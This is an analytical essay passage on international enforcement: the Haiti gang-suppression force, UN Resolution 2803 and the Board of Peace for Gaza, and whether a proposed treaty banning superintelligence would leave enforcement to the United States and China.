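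The three abstaining governments' objections had changed little. China said Haiti's crisis was "not simply a security issue" and blamed poor governance and collusion between police and gangs. Russia said late deployment had also delayed preparations for elections. Europa Press' *El Consejo de Seguridad prorroga seis meses la misión contra las pandillas* (2026) reported that all three questioned a response centred on security.

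Haiti's prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, presided over the force's official launch in October, according to Alwihda Info's *Haïti : déploiement effectif de la Force de répression des gangs* (2026). At the end of that month, troop numbers were still far below the plan, while the American embassy publicized a 600-ton airlift of equipment, according to The Rio Times' *Haiti Anti-Gang Force Gets 600-Ton Airlift* (2026). On 22 November, the force fought gangs in two communes of the capital, and at least six gang members died, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *Al menos seis miembros de bandas haitianas mueren en operación* (2026).

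The Council's controls cover only part of this fighting. A Haitian Times article, which Carroll (2026) reposted in *Bullets Flying in every Direction in Haiti*, lists six forces opposing the gangs. They include Salvadoran troops, listed separately from the UN-backed force, and a task force under the prime minister's office led by the company of Erik Prince, an American military contractor. El Espectador's *Haití y las cinco fuerzas que enfrentan a las bandas armadas* (2026) lists five and attributes some of the difficulty in regaining territory to poor coordination. It will also be harder to establish who fired a particular shot where several forces operate in the same streets.

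### Resolution 2803, clause by clause

The war in Gaza began in October 2023, when Hamas, the Islamist group that governed the territory, attacked Israel. A ceasefire took effect on 10 October 2025 under a twenty-point plan that President Donald Trump had announced the previous month. The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2803 (2025) on 17 November by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining.

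The Council determined in the preamble that the situation in Gaza "threatens the regional peace and the security of neighboring states". It did not mention Chapter VII. It endorsed Trump's plan in paragraph 1 and attached the plan as an annex.

In paragraph 2 the Council welcomed a Board of Peace as Gaza's transitional administration. Under the annexed plan, Trump would chair it. The Board is to serve until the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, has "satisfactorily completed" a programme of reforms. The Council did not specify who would decide whether the reforms were satisfactory.

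Paragraph 3 concerns humanitarian aid. Paragraph 4 allows the Board and its member states to set up bodies to run Gaza's administration and reconstruction, and to arrange immunities for the force's personnel. Under paragraph 5, those bodies answer to the Board and are funded by voluntary contributions. In paragraph 6, the Council calls on the World Bank and others to finance reconstruction.

Paragraph 7 authorizes a temporary International Stabilization Force under a "unified command acceptable to" the Board. The force may use "all necessary measures" to carry out its mandate, consistent with international law. Its tasks are to help secure the borders, ensure that Gaza is demilitarized, protect civilians and aid operations, and train Palestinian police. It may also take on "such additional tasks as may be necessary" for the plan, so its mandate could be widened without another vote.

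The force must work in "close consultation and cooperation" with Egypt and Israel. Israeli troops are to withdraw as the force establishes control, following milestones agreed among the Israeli army, the force, the plan's guarantors and the United States. Israel can keep troops in a security perimeter until Gaza is "properly secure". Paragraph 7 puts the force under the Board's "strategic guidance". The Charter assigned "strategic direction" to the Military Staff Committee, where five powers would have had to agree. In January 2026 the White House named an American general, Jasper Jeffers, as the force's commander.

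The authorization lasts until 31 December 2027, and any renewal of the force is to be "in full cooperation and coordination with" Egypt, Israel and the participating states (paragraph 8). The Council asked governments for troops and money (paragraph 9) and the Board for a written progress report every six months (paragraph 10).

| Resolution | Who directs the force | Who reports, and when | End date |
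|---|---|---|---|
| 84 (1950), Korea | The United States | The United States, "as appropriate" | None |
| 678 (1990), Kuwait | The participating states, as they agree among themselves | The participating states, "regularly" | None |
| 2793 (2025) and 2829 (2026), Haiti | A commander chosen by the standing group of partners | The UN Secretary-General, every six months | 31 March 2027 |
| 2803 (2025), Gaza | A unified command acceptable to the Board of Peace and under its guidance | The Board of Peace, every six months | 31 December 2027 |

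The Council has better formal oversight of the Gaza force than it had of the forces in Korea or Kuwait. It will receive reports at fixed intervals, and from 2028 the United States cannot use its veto to prolong the authorization. Until then, the United States can veto any attempt to end the mission early. However, the reports will come from the body that directs the force, and the Council did not ask for figures on civilian deaths or detentions. For Haiti, the six-monthly report comes from the Secretary-General, who did not run the operation.

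### The Board of Peace

In 1950 and 1990 the Council gave permission to governments, which are UN members bound by the UN Charter. For Gaza it gave permission partly to a new organization, whose members signed its founding charter in January 2026. JURIST's *A Veto You Can't See*, a critical commentary, examines that charter article by article.

The Board's charter names Trump as chairman, separately from his role as the American representative, and sets no limit on his term. He invites members and designates his successor. The Board's decisions need his approval, and he has the final say on what the charter means. He can be replaced only if he resigns or if an executive board that he selects unanimously finds him incapacitated. A member state's term is limited to three years unless it pays more than $1 billion in cash within the first year. The White House said the money was for Gaza's reconstruction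 and was not a fee for joining. Of the 62 invited countries, 28 had joined by the summer of 2026.

Until the mandate expires, other Council members who dislike an order given to the force cannot overrule the chairman without a resolution, which the United States can veto. JURIST argues that the Council lent its authority to a body it "cannot oversee". That is right about this period but goes a little too far overall, because the Council can refuse to renew the mandate, and it questioned the Board's envoy in November 2026. The commentary also recommends that the Council include a sunset clause when it authorizes such bodies in future, although Resolution 2803 already has one.

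The Board's legal form is also unsettled. The Council described it as having international legal personality, but in June 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators that the administration would turn it into an international nongovernmental organization, which normally has legal personality only under national law. The change would make it harder to determine who is responsible for the Board's acts, and the American government might be able to argue that those acts are not its own.

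### The case for the resolution

The American delegate acknowledged concerns about missing details but said that a vote against the text was "a vote to return to war". Panama's delegate said that the perfect was the enemy of the good, and others agreed, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes International Stabilization Force in Gaza, Adopting Resolution 2803 (2025)* (2025). Algeria supported the text, citing its endorsement by Arab and Muslim countries. Pakistan also voted in favour, although the drafters had left out several of its suggestions, including a clear path to Palestinian statehood.

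The argument that no other plan could stop the war has some merit. The United States had more influence over Israel than any other government, and Israel would hardly have accepted a force under the Secretary-General. JCFA, an Israeli think tank, considers the link between Israeli withdrawal and verified disarmament an essential safeguard. Without a foreign force, Israeli troops had a reason to stay and nobody was available to replace them.

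However, the ceasefire was already more than five weeks old when the Council voted, so members were not choosing simply between this text and immediate war. The argument also does not explain why the force needed so little supervision. The Council could have accepted American leadership and still asked for an independent monitor, or for quarterly reports that included casualties. Washington wanted the resolution because it gave governments a framework for sending troops, which should have given the other members some bargaining power. They used it mainly to obtain a conditional reference to Palestinian statehood.

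China abstained because it found the text "vague and unclear" about the Board and the force and thought the United States had rushed it. Russia warned against the resolution becoming a "fig leaf" for American and Israeli experiments, and said that disarming Hamas by force could make the troops a party to the conflict. Neither country vetoed the resolution; a veto would have set either one against the Arab governments that supported the plan. According to Middle East Eye, Hamas rejected the resolution as an attempt to impose an international trusteeship.

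### Legal objections

Just Security's *An Analysis of Resolution 2803 and the International Stabilization Force* questions the legal basis of the force. It first objects that the Council did not cite Chapter VII and found a threat to "regional" peace, whereas Article 39 of the Charter refers to international peace, though it accepts that the Council need not name the chapter. This objection is fairly weak, because a threat to neighbouring states is international in any ordinary sense and "all necessary measures" is the Council's usual phrase for permitting force.

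It also argues that the force cannot be impartial, because it must cooperate closely with Israel. The Israeli army helps set the milestones for its own withdrawal, while Egypt has no clear place in those talks and Palestinians have none. Peacekeepers should be impartial, but a force sent to enforce a decision need not be, and the coalition that freed Kuwait was not. The problem is that governments have presented the Gaza force as both a peacekeeping force and an enforcement force. Rubio said it "shouldn't be a fighting force", yet its mandate includes destroying military infrastructure, and Hamas at first refused to disarm.

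The strongest objection concerns self-determination, a people's right to choose its own political future, which the Charter requires the Council to respect. Under Resolution 2803, outsiders oversee Gaza's government and judge the Palestinian Authority's reforms, after which conditions for statehood "may finally be in place". The Council can renew the force without consulting Palestinians. The Palestinian Authority welcomed the resolution, which probably amounts to consent, but it has not governed Gaza since 2007. Sierra Leone voted for the text but said that the Council cannot "extinguish, suspend or condition" the right to statehood.

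### Israel's narrower mandate

A year after the vote, the force had still not deployed in Gaza. Board officials had envisaged 20,000 troops. *Israel Says It Will Allow US-Backed International Force Into Gaza* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Israel had approved 200 of them for a pilot in a zone near Rafah, in southern Gaza, and that it later froze the process. On 30 July, Hamas and other Palestinian factions agreed to disarm under a verified process and hand power to a committee of technocrats. Neither had happened by the end of November.

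On 29 November Israel's caretaker government approved an "initial pilot" of the force with "one mission: disarming Hamas". Reuters' *Israel approves limited International Stabilization Force mission to enter Gaza* (2026) describes this mandate as narrower than the Council's and reports that the Board had been pressing Israel to allow some progress. Al-Monitor's *Israel approves 'pilot' deployment of Gaza stabilisation force* (2026) notes that the force's wider goals include facilitating aid and training police. Israel also ruled out any reconstruction until Hamas had disarmed and all of Gaza was demilitarized, according to Pakistan Tribune's *Israel clears a pilot deployment of the international stabilization force in Gaza* (2026). Hamas replied that Israel had its own obligations, including a real ceasefire and the entry of aid.

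Israel's decision does not change the resolution, which still allows the force to protect civilians or escort aid. But Israel decides whether foreign troops can enter Gaza, so it can keep them out until they accept its terms. King Fahd had a similar power in 1990, when an attack from Saudi soil needed his consent, but Saudi Arabia was part of the coalition and sent its own troops to fight. Israel belongs to neither the force nor the Council, and it is a party to the conflict the force is meant to end.

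The Council made this easier by requiring close consultation with Israel without specifying what would happen if Israel disagreed. Israel accepted the part of the mandate that most serves its aims. The tasks it left out include protecting civilians, which could bring the force into dispute with the Israeli army. Gaza's health authorities had counted 1,679 Palestinians killed since the ceasefire began, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Contributing governments also have to decide whether to send soldiers for only the most dangerous task. Russia told the Council in 2025 that no potential contributor had agreed to peace enforcement.

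American influence is limited here too. Trump chairs the Board, and his son-in-law Jared Kushner, a senior Board official, warned in November that Israel was heading towards pariah status. Yet more than a year of American sponsorship had produced only permission for a pilot.

The Council discussed Gaza on 30 November. The Board's envoy, Nickolay Mladenov, said that Israel had only partly met its ceasefire commitments and urged it to stop strikes that did not address an immediate threat, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel has only partly met Gaza commitments*. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu answered that Israel acted only for its security. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, demanded that Hamas disarm unconditionally and criticized Israel for not keeping its commitments. Mladenov welcomed an agreement on the force's legal status that Israel had signed the day before, but gave no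 date for the first troops to enter.

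## Whether enforcement of an AI treaty would fall to the strongest states

Some researchers want a treaty to stop governments and companies from developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every intellectual task. They argue that nobody yet knows how to control such a system, and that losing control of one could lead to human extinction. They think a ban has to cover everyone, because a country that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals. Experts disagree about the danger, but many put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act now and not wait for "another warning shot".

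### No such treaty exists yet

By early December 2026, governments had not adopted any treaty that both limits how powerful AI may become and gives someone the power to enforce the limits. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, deals with human rights and democracy and relies largely on its parties to report on themselves.

In September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that the American government would reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Later that week, he and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for defusing serious incidents. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

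At talks in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the American treasury secretary as saying the two did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

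Larger groups of states have issued statements, such as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which refers to a "collective responsibility" to protect citizens. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wanted independent evaluation of powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents. Those measures would produce evidence but would not stop a government that ignored it.

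### How the draft agreement would work

Scher and colleagues have written the fullest draft of a treaty with enforcement powers, which has fifteen articles and a commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with methods similar to today's to kill everyone. They offer the text as an example for negotiators and acknowledge that governments lack the political will to adopt it. However, the new channel between Washington and Beijing resembles one of the early steps they recommend.

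The draft bans training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that the parties can monitor. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because such methods have cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year.

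An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and it can expand. Under Article III, all its "proactive" decisions require consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections. Under Article XIV, the Council's members can agree among themselves to amend the treaty for every party. The other parties may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The UN Charter gives smaller states more protection, since two-thirds of all members must ratify an amendment, including the Security Council's five permanent members.

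Scher and colleagues argue that this structure reflects where power over AI lies and that a small body can change the rules quickly. They say it emulates the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees nuclear safeguards. But that board has 35 members and decides by majority, so no government can block it alone.

Article X lets any party ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The Executive Council must approve it by consensus, and the host country then has 24 hours to grant access. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection on their own soil. The draft takes challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a much larger council votes to stop it.

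Under Article XI, a party that suspects another of cheating notifies it and should receive an explanation within five days. If this fails, the Executive Council can intervene. When it finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend forcible steps to stop prohibited AI development, which the draft calls Protective Actions. Article XII governs these actions, which may include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

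### A case outside the treaty

Suppose a state outside the treaty starts training a model above the limit of 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that this would take 16 H100 chips about two years. With 1,600 chips, which would have cost around $50 million at 2025 prices, it would take about a week. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about those with 1,000, so the state might finish before anyone noticed.

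If someone did notice a violation, American and Chinese intelligence agencies would probably hold most of the evidence. The technical body would collect reports from governments and whistleblowers, but it would have no satellites or spies of its own. It would have to give the United States and China everything it learned, unfiltered, while other parties would have no right to the same access.

Article II presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without approval is trying to create superintelligence, so the evidence would not have to show what the model was for. This avoids arguments about intent that nobody could settle in time, but between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about three times the permitted number of operations to train. A state could therefore become a target for building a model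 no more capable than one its neighbours already use.

Any party could decide on its own to use force. Article XII requires credible evidence and a necessary and proportionate response, and it describes force as a last resort. The party should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The attacker would judge whether it had time for these measures, and it could nearly always say it did not if the target was a training run that lasts a week.

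Few states could carry out an attack far from home to enforce an AI treaty. The attacker would very probably be the United States, China or a country that one of them supported.

The action must end when the parties' institutions certify that the banned activity has stopped, when the surrender or destruction of the chips is verified, or when the attacker decides that the threat has passed. An attacker on the Executive Council could block the certification, which would give it something close to a reverse veto over ending the action. But it could not easily deny that a building had been destroyed when everyone could see the damage in satellite images.

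The Executive Council must review every Protective Action afterwards. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can punish the attacker with the same measures it uses for other violations. The draft does not require members to step aside from reviews of their own conduct, so the consensus rule could let the United States or China block a finding against itself or an ally. That rule covers "proactive" decisions, a term the draft does not define. A finding that led to sanctions would be hard to describe as anything else, although one could argue that a review is not proactive and so needs no consensus.

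The state under attack could not file a complaint, because only parties can raise disputes under Article XI. A small party that attacked a neighbour and had no ally on the Executive Council would face a real review, but the strongest parties would not.

The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft "authorizes" Protective Actions, but a treaty cannot remove the rights of a state that never joined it, and the UN Charter would override it wherever the two conflicted. Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence under Article 51, which they extend to pre-emptive action. That article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The parties' promise not to treat a Protective Action as aggression would not bind the target, which could claim a right to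 fight back.

### Comparison with Resolution 678

In 1990 the United States needed a Security Council vote to claim the Council's authority to fight Iraq. The resulting Resolution 678 set few written limits. The draft AI treaty requires no such vote but sets more limits.

| | Resolution 678 (1990) | Draft AI agreement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to use force | The Security Council permits it, then the states helping Kuwait decide | Any party, with no earlier vote |
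| Evidence of the breach | Iraq's open occupation of Kuwait | Largely American and Chinese intelligence |
| Permitted aims | Free Kuwait and restore peace "in the area" | Stop the development of superintelligence |
| Excluded aims | None | Regime change, territory, resources and wider military aims |
| Account of the action | "Regularly" to the Security Council | A public statement of reasons, targets and conditions for stopping |
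| End | No end date | When the threat is over, by any of three tests |
| Review | None required | By the Executive Council, for every action |
| Who can block an adverse finding | Any permanent member of the Security Council | Very probably any member of the Executive Council |

The written limits address real faults of earlier mandates. A ban on regime change would have counted against NATO's campaign in Libya, and a public list of conditions for stopping might have shown when NATO had met its original aim. But NATO's governments always denied that they were using force to remove Gaddafi. Enforcing a ban on regime change requires a body that can reject such a denial, and here that body would need the accused state's consent if that state sat on the Executive Council.

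The missing vote also weakens other states' bargaining position before any fighting starts. In Voeten's bargaining model, a rival can win concessions because acting alone has disadvantages for the strong state. Article XII of the draft reduces those disadvantages, because parties agree in advance not to answer a "measured" Protective Action with reprisals or sanctions. A state that would have had to bargain for support in 1990 could act first under this treaty and explain itself afterwards.

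### Explicit rules and the risk of domination

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar treaties usually don't mention the use of force, but give two reasons for spelling it out. First, a clear threat deters better, particularly when a government wrongly believes that superintelligence would serve its interests. Second, whatever a treaty says, states will attack a project they think could kill everyone, so the treaty should at least define when they may act and what they may not do.

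The second reason is hard to dismiss. The United States enforced no-fly zones over Iraq and NATO bombed Yugoslavia without Security Council authorization, when far less than human survival was at stake. A rule against annexing territory also helps honest governments plan a limited attack and gives their critics a standard to cite. The risk is that governments would come to justify force with weaker evidence and lesser dangers, because the treaty had made using it respectable.

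The director-general of the technical body can immediately change the training threshold for thirty days if delay would pose a security risk, and the Executive Council can make the change permanent. The United States and China could thus lower the threshold above which a third country risks attack, without that country's vote. Parties could also keep using models trained before the treaty, however large, so companies in the two leading countries would keep products that newcomers could not lawfully match. A party that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it would still be open to attack afterwards.

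The leading states would lose something under the treaty too. The United States would give up its technological lead, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, and people everywhere could keep using the many openly released models. If nearly all other governments shared the fear behind the treaty, they might accept American and Chinese enforcement for the sake of safety, much as most governments accepted American command in 1991. Governments that doubted the danger would see two AI powers using force to protect their position.

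### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Scher and colleagues list the June 2025 attacks on Iran's nuclear sites among their precedents but do not discuss whether the attacks were lawful. They also cite Operation Desert Fox, which the Security Council had not authorized. Such precedents show that strong states use force against forbidden technology, but not that other states accept this use of force.

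On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day. During the fighting, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles struck three nuclear sites, including the underground enrichment plant at Fordow, and a ceasefire followed two days later. The United States afterwards told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel.

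An international agency had supplied part of the evidence, but its board had not recommended force. The Israeli and American governments decided on the attacks and carried them out themselves. The Security Council held emergency meetings but adopted no resolution, and the United States could have vetoed any that criticized the attacks.

The attacks would probably not have met the draft's own conditions. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on 15 June, so it is hard to call Israel's attack a last resort. Israel also went beyond disabling nuclear plants by killing senior commanders and bombing the state broadcaster. Supporters of the strikes can reply that Iran had enriched uranium close to weapons grade despite years of sanctions and talks, and that waiting for certainty might have meant acting too late. Advocates of Protective Actions would make the same argument about AI.

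The use of force also damaged the inspection system that had produced the evidence. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in early July, and inspectors could no longer verify where its most highly enriched uranium was. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. A trained model could be even harder to locate after a strike on a data centre, since someone can copy it onto a few storage drives and carry it away.

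### Limits built into the chips

States would need less force if AI chips could not run prohibited training. In *Part III* of their study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine how a secure processor attached to each chip could verify or restrict the chip's use. An enclosure around the chip could disable it in response to tampering.

The first difficulty is that a government would worry that a rival had hidden a flaw in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each build a processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. Neither bloc could then cheat through its own processor alone. Other countries could rely on the device too, as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude, which they would also have to do to rely on an Executive Council of two.

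Inspectors would also have to watch production. If they tested one device in every thousand and an attacker had slipped in a thousand altered ones, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The attacker might accept that risk once but would find it harder to escape detection repeatedly. States would still have to find and track older chips without the processor.

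Hardware controls also leave open who may switch a chip off. Scher and colleagues' draft allows for chips that the Executive Council can disable remotely if it cannot verify compliance. Disabling them would require consensus, so the United States and China could use the power on others but block its use on themselves. Their commentary mentions two stronger options. The United States and China could install switches that let either permanently shut down the other's clusters, or all new chips could need regular approval from several parties to keep working.

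With regular approvals, a chip stops working unless the approvers renew its licence. Any one of them could then shut down a treaty violator's chips without military force, but it could also shut down a hospital's computers during a trade dispute. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc might exploit deliberate flaws in a licensing mechanism to restrict its rival's chips.

Even this design relies on the threat of retaliation, which Aarne and Petrie assume would deter tampering. The technology is also not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that most verification methods needed years of research, though one version of the secure processor might take less than two years to design and test. In the meantime, Scher and Thiergart would rely on physical inspections, which require governments to let foreigners into their data centres.

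### Mutual sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system without a treaty body in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then led the AI company Scale AI. They argue that any state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in this situation.

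The idea addresses the case that the draft treaty handles worst, a violation by the United States or China, because neither would need the other's consent to respond. It also gives each country a reason to show that its own projects are harmless, which could lead to inspections.

Deterrence of this kind requires each side to know what the other is doing and which act will bring an attack. A missile launch is easy to recognize, but the step from a permitted model to a dangerous one may not be, and improved training methods leave little that satellites can detect. A government that feared it was about to lose the race might attack too early, and one that thought its work was hidden might not be deterred. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make the stages of escalation clear and to build data centres away from cities, which would reduce these dangers somewhat.

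Under mutual sabotage, the strongest states would by definition enforce the limits, and they would answer only to each other. Other countries would have no formal way to vote on an attack, demand the evidence or ask for a review, although some of them might host the data centres.

### Referral to the Security Council

Nuclear safeguards separate finding a breach from punishing it. Under the IAEA's statute, its board reports violations to the Security Council, which decides what to do. An AI agency could work the same way, and the draft treaty already mentions an appeal to the Security Council as one step before force. Referral to the Council would give the target a hearing, and could produce an authorization that binds states outside the treaty, which the treaty itself cannot bind.

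Referral to the Security Council would also make action slower and easier to block. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board referred North Korea to the Council in April 1993, but the Council imposed broad sanctions only in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. A similar thirteen-year delay would make any limit on AI training meaningless. The Council has never authorized force over a breach of nuclear safeguards alone. For AI, referral would add the vetoes of Britain, France and Russia to those of the United States and China.

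The Security Council has used one method to prevent a veto from blocking punishment. When it lifted sanctions on Iran in 2015, it arranged for them to return thirty days after a complaint unless it voted to keep them off. Any permanent member in favour of sanctions could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China declared the move invalid. A similar default could work for access to AI chips, but it depends on major powers applying sanctions they oppose, and it would be much riskier for military force.

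### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. Punishment for breaking the rules would be certain, and no permanent member could use its veto to protect a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

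The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and insisted on keeping the veto. It had reason to be suspicious, since the United States could count on a majority in the UN and would keep its bombs until the plan's final stage. The commission approved the plan's main points that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Moscow never accepted it. In June 1948 it vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing the majority's proposals.

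Even if the Soviet Union had accepted the plan, it would have been unclear who would punish a great power. The talks on Article 43 forces were failing in the same years, and without those forces, punishing the Soviet Union would have meant a war led by the United States. Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, thought the punishment clause added nothing to the plan and would almost certainly drive the Soviet Union away.

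An AI treaty that let a majority order force against the United States or China would meet the same objection, and neither would be likely to join. A smaller exception to the veto could take away a member's vote only when the Executive Council reviewed that member's own Protective Action. Other states couldn't use this rule to start a war against that member, but they could at least establish on the record that it had broken the treaty. The rule would work properly only in a council with more than two members, because in a council of two the only judge left would be the member's chief rival.

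### What would recur and what would differ

An AI treaty would recreate several of the conditions that left the UN dependent on powerful states. The technical body would have inspectors but no troops, and only a few governments could find a hidden data centre, disable it from a distance and withstand retaliation. Time would also be short, since a training run could be over in a week. When South Korea was invaded, the Security Council recommended military help within two days and accepted American command ten days after that, without requiring much supervision. Writing the rules on force before a crisis would at least spare negotiators from drafting them in a similar hurry.

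The AI draft has two rival leaders, whereas the United States led the wars in Korea and Kuwait while the Soviet Union was absent or agreed to stand aside. Under the draft, neither Washington nor Beijing could use the Executive Council against a third state without the other's consent, which is a stronger check than the UN had in either war. But Article XII also lets each act alone, and the Council could not then censure it without its own consent. The Soviet Union used its UN veto to block criticism of its intervention in Hungary in 1956, and the United States did the same over Grenada in 1983. The United States and China might each end up policing their own friends and neighbours.

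Some smaller states would have more influence than most contributors had in Korea. According to Scher and colleagues, one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the advanced processors that AI uses. Cutting off a violator's supplies would require the cooperation of the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, much as attacking Iraq from Saudi soil required King Fahd's. The draft gives neither government a seat on the Executive Council, and Taiwan, which China claims, could take part only through a special arrangement.

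The location of the likely targets matters most. Iraq and North Korea were much weaker than the states that fought them. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had counted, and China about 15 percent. The projects most likely to produce superintelligence would therefore be inside the two countries in charge of preventing it. The UN Charter could exempt the great powers from enforcement and still protect small states from one another, but an AI treaty with the same exemption would fail at its main task. The United States and China would have to restrain each other through inspectors in each other's data centres, any shut-off switches they had agreed to install, and the threat of sabotage against another nuclear power.
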